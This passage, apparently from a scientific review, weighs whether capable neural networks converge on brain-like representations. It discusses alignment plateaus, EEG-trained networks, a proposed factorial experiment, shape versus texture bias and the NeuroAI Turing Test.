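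Alignment levelled off on all eight datasets, and additional training images helped more than additional weights. Large public networks that were not used in the fitting followed the same curves. Different architectures also reached similar scores, which extends an earlier result by Gokce and Schrimpf to many more kinds of brain data.

The plateau and the decline may be compatible. Gokce and colleagues found that more accurate networks matched the brain better, with diminishing returns, but they averaged over all the visual areas, which could hide a decline in IT. That comparison also included only networks trained on ImageNet or EcoSet, whereas many of the most accurate networks that Linsley and colleagues tested had learned from much larger datasets.

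The score at which networks level off depends partly on how much brain data researchers have. When Gokce and colleagues fitted the regression to more pairs of images and responses, scores rose steadily on every dataset. The plateau may therefore be partly due to having too little data to fit the regression well, rather than to the networks themselves.

They also trained networks further on brain recordings. In one transformer, average alignment rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy on ImageNet fell from 78.3 to 76.9 per cent. The gains usually carried over to other datasets, including some made with other recording methods. The researchers infer that ordinary training, not the architecture, causes the plateau. A gain of 0.006 only slightly supports that conclusion, but it does suggest that the networks had missed something common to several kinds of brain recording.

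Gokce and Schrimpf found that as networks grew larger and were trained on more data, their choices kept getting closer to those of primates, even after their measured similarity to activity in the visual cortex had levelled off.

For language, *Brain-Language Model Alignment* reviewed 25 fMRI studies from 2023 to 2025 and concluded that they support the Platonic hypothesis, though the shared-data explanation also predicts a growing match.

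If alignment with the brain levels off together across networks of many designs, that favours convergence among networks. If it levels off far below the noise ceiling, the networks are converging on something that includes only part of what the brain represents. The universal claim could still hold if the regression is at fault or if the networks still lack some ability. The evidence against it would be stronger if alignment stayed flat with far more brain data and with networks trained on a much wider range of tasks.

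### Networks trained on brain recordings

People don't compose EEG recordings as they do photographs, so networks trained on EEG differ usefully from those usually tested. In *The Platonic Brain*, Waehner, Tagliazucchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether such networks converge. They gave 14 networks from five families the EEG of six people watching three hours of a television comedy. They then compared the networks' representations of each ten-second stretch, using linear CKA and mutual nearest neighbours with k = 5.

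To control for slow changes in brain activity, the researchers shifted one network's sequence of responses relative to the other's, moving whatever fell off the end back to the start. They then subtracted the average score across all possible shifts from the original score. Unlike ordinary shuffling, shifting preserves the slow changes and breaks only the match in timing. All 78 pairs of networks from different families scored significantly above the shifted baseline on the nearest-neighbour measure, and 75 did on CKA.

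The researchers measured capability by how well a network's activations predicted 16 standard properties of the EEG, such as the strength of particular brain rhythms. Within families, more capable networks aligned better with networks from other families on both metrics. Size was a poor guide to capability. In one family, the smallest network, with 254 million weights, predicted the properties better than the largest, with 1.7 billion.

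This result supports the prediction that better networks agree more, using an unusual kind of data. But the measure of capability may produce part of the trend, because two networks that both represent the strength of each rhythm will resemble each other for that reason, whatever else they represent. A stronger test would rank the networks on separate tasks, such as identifying stages of sleep. All the networks also analysed the same signals, so their agreement may reflect the structure of EEG rather than the structure of the outside world.

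The evidence that EEG networks converge with other kinds of network was weaker. The researchers gave frames from the series to vision networks and descriptions of the scenes to language models. More capable EEG networks had higher CKA with the language models, but the trend was inconsistent for vision networks, and nearest-neighbour agreement showed no consistent trend for either. In one comparison, agreement between EEG and vision networks seemed to rise with the size of the EEG network, but the time-shifted baseline rose about as much.

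Waehner and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared vision and language models directly with fMRI recordings of the viewers. Larger models gained little alignment beyond what the slow changes could explain. Studies that use films or stories to show that alignment grows with model size therefore need a similar control. The positive findings are also preliminary because they come from only 14 networks, six viewers and one television series.

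### A factorial experiment

None of these studies varied data, senses, goals and architecture independently. A factorial experiment would train a network for every combination of these factors, so researchers could measure each factor's effect and whether it depends on the others. One possible design follows.

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Convolutional, transformer, recurrent |
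| Objective | Naming objects, steering without collisions, predicting the next moment of input |
| Data source | Recordings that people aimed and selected, recordings from devices on animals or vehicles that nobody aimed |
| Sensor | Colour camera, low-resolution ultraviolet camera, sonar |

This makes 54 combinations, and training each from three sets of starting weights gives 162 networks. The three sensors should record the same scenes at the same time, so that changing the sensor doesn't also change the places and objects. Researchers should test every network at several stages of training. They should also set a minimum level of performance for each network on its own task in advance, so that they can't excuse a mismatch afterwards.

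They would then compare the networks with people, macaques, mice and echolocating bats. All the animals would encounter the same real objects, which vary in size, shape, distance and colour, but the bats would encounter them in the dark. Each network would receive recordings of the objects from its own sensor. Agreement between individuals of a species would give the noise ceiling.

Testing several species is essential because a sensor's effect may reverse from one to another. Suppose the average scores, again invented, are as follows.

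| | Macaque | Bat |
|---|---|---|
| Camera networks | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Sonar networks | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The sensor makes no difference to the average score across both species. Testing macaques alone would suggest that cameras produce more brain-like networks in general, but comparing the two species shows that each brain more closely matches networks with a similar sense. If these gaps of 0.2 shrank towards zero as the networks grew, that would favour universal convergence, whereas gaps that levelled off would favour the Umwelt hypothesis, unless information missing from one sensor's data could explain them. Researchers should therefore calculate separate scores for objects that differ in size, shape or distance, which both cameras and sonar can register, and for objects that differ only in colour.

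The next table gives each hypothesis's predictions for networks that perform their own tasks well.

| Hypothesis | Architecture | Objective | Data source | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal convergence | Differences shrink with training | Differences shrink as each network learns more tasks | Little effect if the information is the same | Little effect for properties that both sensors register |
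| Umwelt hypothesis | Networks with constraints like a species' own match it best | Each species best matches networks with similar goals | Human-made recordings favour the match with people | Sonar suits bats and cameras suit primates, even in large networks |
| Shared human-made data | Little effect | Little effect | Human-made recordings produce a much better match with people | Little effect if people made the recordings |
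| Contravariance | No prediction for very different designs | High alignment if network and animal perform the same hard task | Little effect if the outputs still agree | No prediction |
| Architecture-specific claim, contrastive version | The named kind leads in the named brain area | No prediction | No prediction | No prediction |

Recording from brains would be the hardest part, especially in bats, and reliable scores would require many objects. A smaller experiment could use two settings of each factor, for 16 combinations, and begin with macaques and mice. Both species should see the same objects and be recorded with the same kind of electrodes, since differences in method have made earlier comparisons between species hard to interpret.

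## Which findings would refute each claim

If universal convergence is true, a large vision network should match human V4, provided that the network is capable enough, it receives the information V4 represents, the brain data are reliable and the metric can detect a match. A poor match would therefore mean that either the universal claim is false or at least one of these conditions is not met.

The physicist Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early twentieth century. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Duhem held that physicists can test hypotheses only in groups, and that when a prediction fails, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed". One of his examples was the theory that light consists of particles, which implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Foucault found the opposite. Duhem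 thought physicists could have kept the particle theory by changing their assumptions about how water acts on the particles.

Blaming another assumption is sometimes the right response. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They tried the same explanation for Mercury's orbit, but the planet they proposed, Vulcan, does not exist.

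The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to tell good rescues of a theory from bad ones. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains, he thought scientists work within research programmes, each with a hard core of central claims and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that scientists adjust when predictions fail. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions that its rivals don't make, and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain failures afterwards. Lakatos did not expect scientists to abandon a programme quickly. Copernicus's theory implied that nearby stars should appear to shift as the Earth moves, and astronomers kept the theory for nearly three centuries before anyone detected the shift.

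Huh and colleagues revised the universal claim's auxiliary assumptions when they limited convergence to the information that two systems' inputs share. The revised claim correctly predicted that more detailed captions would improve the alignment between language and vision models. By Lakatos's standard, this result counts only slightly in the claim's favor, because the Umwelt hypothesis and the shared-data explanation predict the same thing.

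### What each defence has to fix in advance

**The system was not capable enough.** A defender who says this needs a measure of capability that does not depend on similarity to brains, and a threshold chosen before the comparison. Accuracy on ImageNet is a poor measure because a threshold based on it can group together networks that differ greatly in how well they recognize overall shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests networks on pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged to form, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other. A network scores a point only if it recognizes both, so it has to use the arrangement of the pieces. A transformer with 76 per cent accuracy on ImageNet scored 24 per cent on this test, while another with 75 per cent accuracy scored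 78 per cent.

Another possible measure is task difficulty, which Yamins and Nayebi quantify as the number of units a network needs to solve the task. Once researchers can estimate this number for real networks, defenders could limit the universal claim to networks that solve tasks above a certain difficulty.

The capability defence also predicts that the mismatch will shrink as the system improves. Defenders should specify how much they expect it to shrink and over what range of improvement, because otherwise they can always attribute the remaining mismatch to the network being too small.

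Defenders of universality may attribute a mismatch to the systems having received different information, but they then need to list the properties that both inputs convey. Researchers could check the list by training a separate classifier on the raw recordings. If the classifier can recover an object's size equally well from photographs and from echoes, a mismatch in how two networks represent size counts against universality. The check still requires some judgement, because a property can be present in a recording but very hard to extract.

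**The difference is noise.** A difference that recurs across repeated measurements, different brains and separately trained copies of a network is neither measurement noise nor an accident of the network's starting weights. On the Anna Karenina reading, whatever systems don't share is error. A further test is therefore to remove the unshared dimensions from a network, which should not hurt its performance on tasks that the defenders name beforehand.

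### Species and individuals

Bosch and colleagues argue that differences between species are too systematic and too useful to be noise. Some animals have senses that others lack, such as migratory birds' ability to detect the Earth's magnetic field. They add that even if limited brain capacity kept every species from reaching a common optimum, that would not explain why the differences suit each species' way of life.

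This is a good argument against the idea that every difference is an error, but it is weaker against the revised universal claim because most of its examples are differences in sensors. A bird that detects magnetic fields receives information that people don't, so the information defence applies. A better counterexample would be two species that receive the same information about an object and still represent it differently. Bosch and colleagues point out that species whose environments overlapped as they evolved also have different representations. But such species can still differ in their senses, so the comparison would have to be limited to properties both can detect.

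People with much the same senses also differ from one another. Bosch and colleagues mention the photograph of a dress that became famous in 2015 because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold. They also mention that cultures differ in how susceptible they are to visual illusions, and that some brain regions seem to develop through experience with reading, cars or Pokémon.

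The dress photo is harder for a universalist to explain than the mantis shrimp's sixteen photoreceptors, because everyone looked at the same picture. Still, people who disagree about the dress's colours agree that it is a dress, and agree about nearly everything else they see. Such small differences refute the idea that capable systems share all their representations, but universality only requires them to share most. The Pokémon case may even support universality, if anyone with the same childhood experience would develop a similar brain region.

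### Whether networks still rely on texture

Another of Bosch and colleagues' counterexamples is that most conventionally trained vision networks rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape. This would be a strong counterexample if it were true of all networks, because the photographs they receive show both shape and texture. The evidence comes mainly from a test that Robert Geirhos and colleagues published in 2019, which uses pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Shape bias is the number of answers that match the shape divided by the number that match either the shape or the texture. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, report a shape bias of about 0.96 for adults and typically 0.2 to 0.4 for networks.

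Later studies have found faults in the cue-conflict test. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the objects, and they often disagreed about the textures. The shape-bias ratio also doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue, since a network that gets 8 per cent of shapes and 2 per cent of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80 and 20 per cent right.

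Kim and colleagues made a new set of images in which each picture contains only a shape or only a texture. A standard ResNet-50 had a texture preference of 0.77 on the old test but 0.49 on the new one, which is almost no preference. Networks from the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 families favoured shape on the new test. However, the new test measures which cues a network can use, while the old one measures which it follows when shape and texture conflict.

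In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and tested 20 people and 12 networks. The table gives accuracy as a fraction of accuracy on the intact photographs.

| | Large squares shuffled | Small squares shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
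| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| ConvNeXtV2 (convolutional) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| CLIP (transformer) | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The basic ResNet-50 performed fairly well without texture but very badly when the experimenters cut the photograph into small squares and shuffled them. It seems to have depended on small pieces of outline. Modern training removed much of this weakness without changing the architecture, and CLIP, which was trained to match images with text, scored close to people in every column. Some of the improvement may come from training on images altered in similar ways to the test images.

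Lu and colleagues brought networks closer to people by imitating how eyesight develops. They began training with blurred, low-contrast, faintly coloured images and gradually changed them to match what a 25-year-old sees. On a large image collection, this raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90, with some loss of accuracy. A milder version reached 0.70 and was slightly more accurate than normal training. The gradual development of contrast sensitivity had the largest effect. The method also raised shape bias in eight other architectures.

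Shape bias differs from the ability to recognize whole shapes, though. Doshi and colleagues found that several ways of increasing shape bias barely improved scores on their rearranged pictures. The best of the 86 networks they tested, which were transformers trained without labels or with text, came close to human performance. In Lu and colleagues' hardest test, objects in a scene are arranged to form a larger abstract shape. Their network identified 36 per cent of the shapes, compared with 21 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 15 per cent for GPT-4o. Those two models are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

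Reliance on texture is therefore no longer good evidence of a fixed difference between people and networks. How the gap closed matters for the universal claim. Some of the networks closest to people had broad training, as universal convergence predicts. But a fairly small network trained on images that mimicked infant vision came closer to human shape bias than much larger networks did, which fits the Umwelt hypothesis better. Burgert and colleagues also found that ResNet-50s trained on satellite images relied more on texture than those trained on everyday photographs, and that most trained on medical images relied heavily on colour. A universalist can answer that each of these networks learned one narrow task.

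These tests measure behaviour, so even a perfect match would not show that the representations agree. Model metamers remain a more serious counterexample because, for every network tested, people recognize metamers generated from its late stages less easily than natural images.

### Retreating to a shared core

A universalist can accept all these differences and reply that capable systems need to share only some dimensions. This reply fits well with Chen and Bonner's finding that many networks and the human brain share a few dimensions.

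The reply replaces universal agreement with the much weaker claim of a shared core. It concedes that most of what a system represents may be specific to that system or to systems with similar senses and goals, and that comparing networks can teach researchers about the brain, at least for whatever the core doesn't explain. Bosch and colleagues could accept most of this.

The claim that systems share a core of dimensions is also harder to refute. Almost any two systems that process images will represent overall brightness, so without further conditions the claim is close to trivial. Its defenders should use one group of systems to name the dimensions in advance, then look for them in a very different group. They should also state how much of the explainable brain activity the core has to account for. If they required half and the named dimensions accounted for a tenth, the claim would fail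 despite some overlap. It would also fail if a class of capable networks, such as those trained on sonar, lacked the named dimensions even though their inputs could have supported them.

### The NeuroAI Turing Test

Each of these claims needs a standard for how similar is similar enough. The noise ceiling is too strict for some purposes, because even two healthy human brains differ. Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, propose that a model should match a brain as well as other brains do. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its behaviour is indistinguishable from a person's. The new test keeps that requirement for models of a whole organism and adds one about internal activity:

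1. Choose a metric M, and correct it for noise.
2. Compute M for every pair of brains. With recordings X₁, X₂ and so on, this gives the set of scores M(Xᵢ, Xⱼ).
3. Compute M between the model and each brain, which gives the set M(X_model, Xᵢ).
4. Run a statistical test of whether the two sets come from the same distribution. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model is not systematically further from the brains than they are from one another.

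Suppose four people's brains match one another at 0.60 on average, and the noise ceiling is 0.80. A network that averages 0.59 with the four brains would reach only 74 per cent of the ceiling but probably pass. A network that averages 0.45 would probably fail, if the scores didn't vary too much.

Feather and colleagues report that models reach about 90 per cent of the agreement between individuals on common datasets from macaque IT, human visual areas and mouse visual cortex. Models come close to it in a region of the rodent brain involved in navigation, but fall clearly short in human hearing and far short in a frontal area of the monkey brain.

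A model can pass too easily if the recordings contain few neurons or stimuli, because brains will then appear to agree less than they really do, which lowers the standard the model has to meet. Feather and colleagues regard this as a fault of the data and recommend checking whether agreement between brains keeps rising as the dataset grows. A model may also pass too easily because it resembles an average brain, and so agrees with each person better than people agree with one another.

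Small numbers of animals also create a problem. With three animals and a symmetric metric such as RSA, there are three scores between brains and three between the model and the brains. Even if all three of the model's scores were lower, a standard two-sided rank test would give a p-value of 0.10, so the test could never detect a difference at the usual threshold of 0.05. The requirement that the model not be systematically further away gives some protection. It would be safer to state in advance the largest gap that still counts as a match, and to collect enough data to rule out a bigger one.

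### Mappings between animals

The result depends on the metric. Thobani and colleagues suggest basing the metric on the functions needed to match one animal's brain to another's. They define the inter-animal transform class as the strictest set of functions that maps responses between individuals as accurately as possible. Researchers then use the same functions, in both directions, to compare a network with a brain.

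Pairing individual neurons is usually too strict, partly because brains differ in size. Estimates of cortical neuron counts vary by up to a factor of two between people. Thobani and colleagues compared several methods on recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice, and on fMRI responses from seven human visual areas. Soft matching, which pairs units but allows partial matches, predicted one individual's responses from another's poorly. Linear regression predicted them much better. Adjusting the regression for the neurons' nonlinear responses improved predictions further in mice but not in people, possibly because fMRI is too coarse.

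A good mapping should also be able to tell brain areas apart. Thobani and colleagues measured this with a silhouette score:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is the average dissimilarity between responses from the same area in different individuals, and b is the average dissimilarity to responses from other areas. If a is 0.3 and b is 0.6, the score is 0.5. A mapping that is too flexible makes different areas look alike, which lowers b. A mapping that is too strict makes the same area look different in two individuals, which raises a. Soft matching scored worse than regression in both species for this reason.

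If the representations in two mice don't resemble each other on some metric, a network's failure to resemble a mouse on that metric is not evidence against convergence.

The method is harder to apply to the universal claim because the right mapping is defined for a particular population, and there is no agreed population of "all capable systems" to derive it from. Researchers could use the mapping needed between people and macaques, or between people and bats, but a match would be weaker evidence the more flexible that mapping had to be.

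### Why one successful network is not enough

If one convolutional network matched a human visual area as well as other human brains do, it would resemble that area on the metric and stimuli tested. But if many other capable networks failed the same test by a wide margin, the first network's success would be part of the evidence against universality.

The universal claim can be true even if some systems fail the test. A macaque brain would probably fail a test based on how closely human brains agree with one another, yet people and macaques could still share most of their representations. A system with superhuman abilities would fail the behavioural part, whatever its representations. Feather and colleagues leave open whether capable networks without the brain's biological constraints would arrive at different representations. Defenders of the universal claim need a lower threshold than this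 test's, and they need to set it before the comparison.

### Possible results and what they would mean

The table covers one human visual area, with convolutional networks as the named kind of network. Its entries apply if researchers agreed in advance on what counts as capable and what counts as a match. Except in the last row, the test must also have been able to detect a real difference. "Stands" means the result neither refutes the claim nor gives it much support.

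| Result | Universal convergence | Resemblance version | Contrastive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional network matches the area as well as other people's brains do, and nobody has tested other networks | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Nearly all convolutional networks match, and nobody has tested other kinds | Stands | Confirmed | Stands |
| Half of all trained convolutional networks fail to match | Stands if the failures were not capable enough, otherwise weakened | Refuted | Stands |
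| Capable networks of many kinds, trained on the same photographs, match equally well | Slightly supported | Confirmed | Refuted |
| Capable networks of many kinds match equally badly | Weakened, and refuted if the same is true of most brain areas | Refuted | Refuted |
| Convolutional networks match much better than equally capable networks with the same training, and the gap persists as all of them improve | Weakened, and refuted if the gap is too large for systems that share most representations | Depends on how high they score | Confirmed |
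| The same gap appears early in training but then vanishes | Slightly supported | Depends on how high they score | Refuted for fully trained networks |
| Capable sonar networks match for size and shape, which their data convey | Strongly supported | Stands | Stands |
| Capable sonar networks differ systematically for size and shape, in every copy, and the gap persists as they improve | Weakened, and refuted if the same is true of most properties that both inputs convey | Stands | Stands |
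| One convolutional network relies on texture where people rely on shape | Stands | Stands | Stands |
| Neither networks nor other people's brains predict the area | Stands | Stands | Stands |
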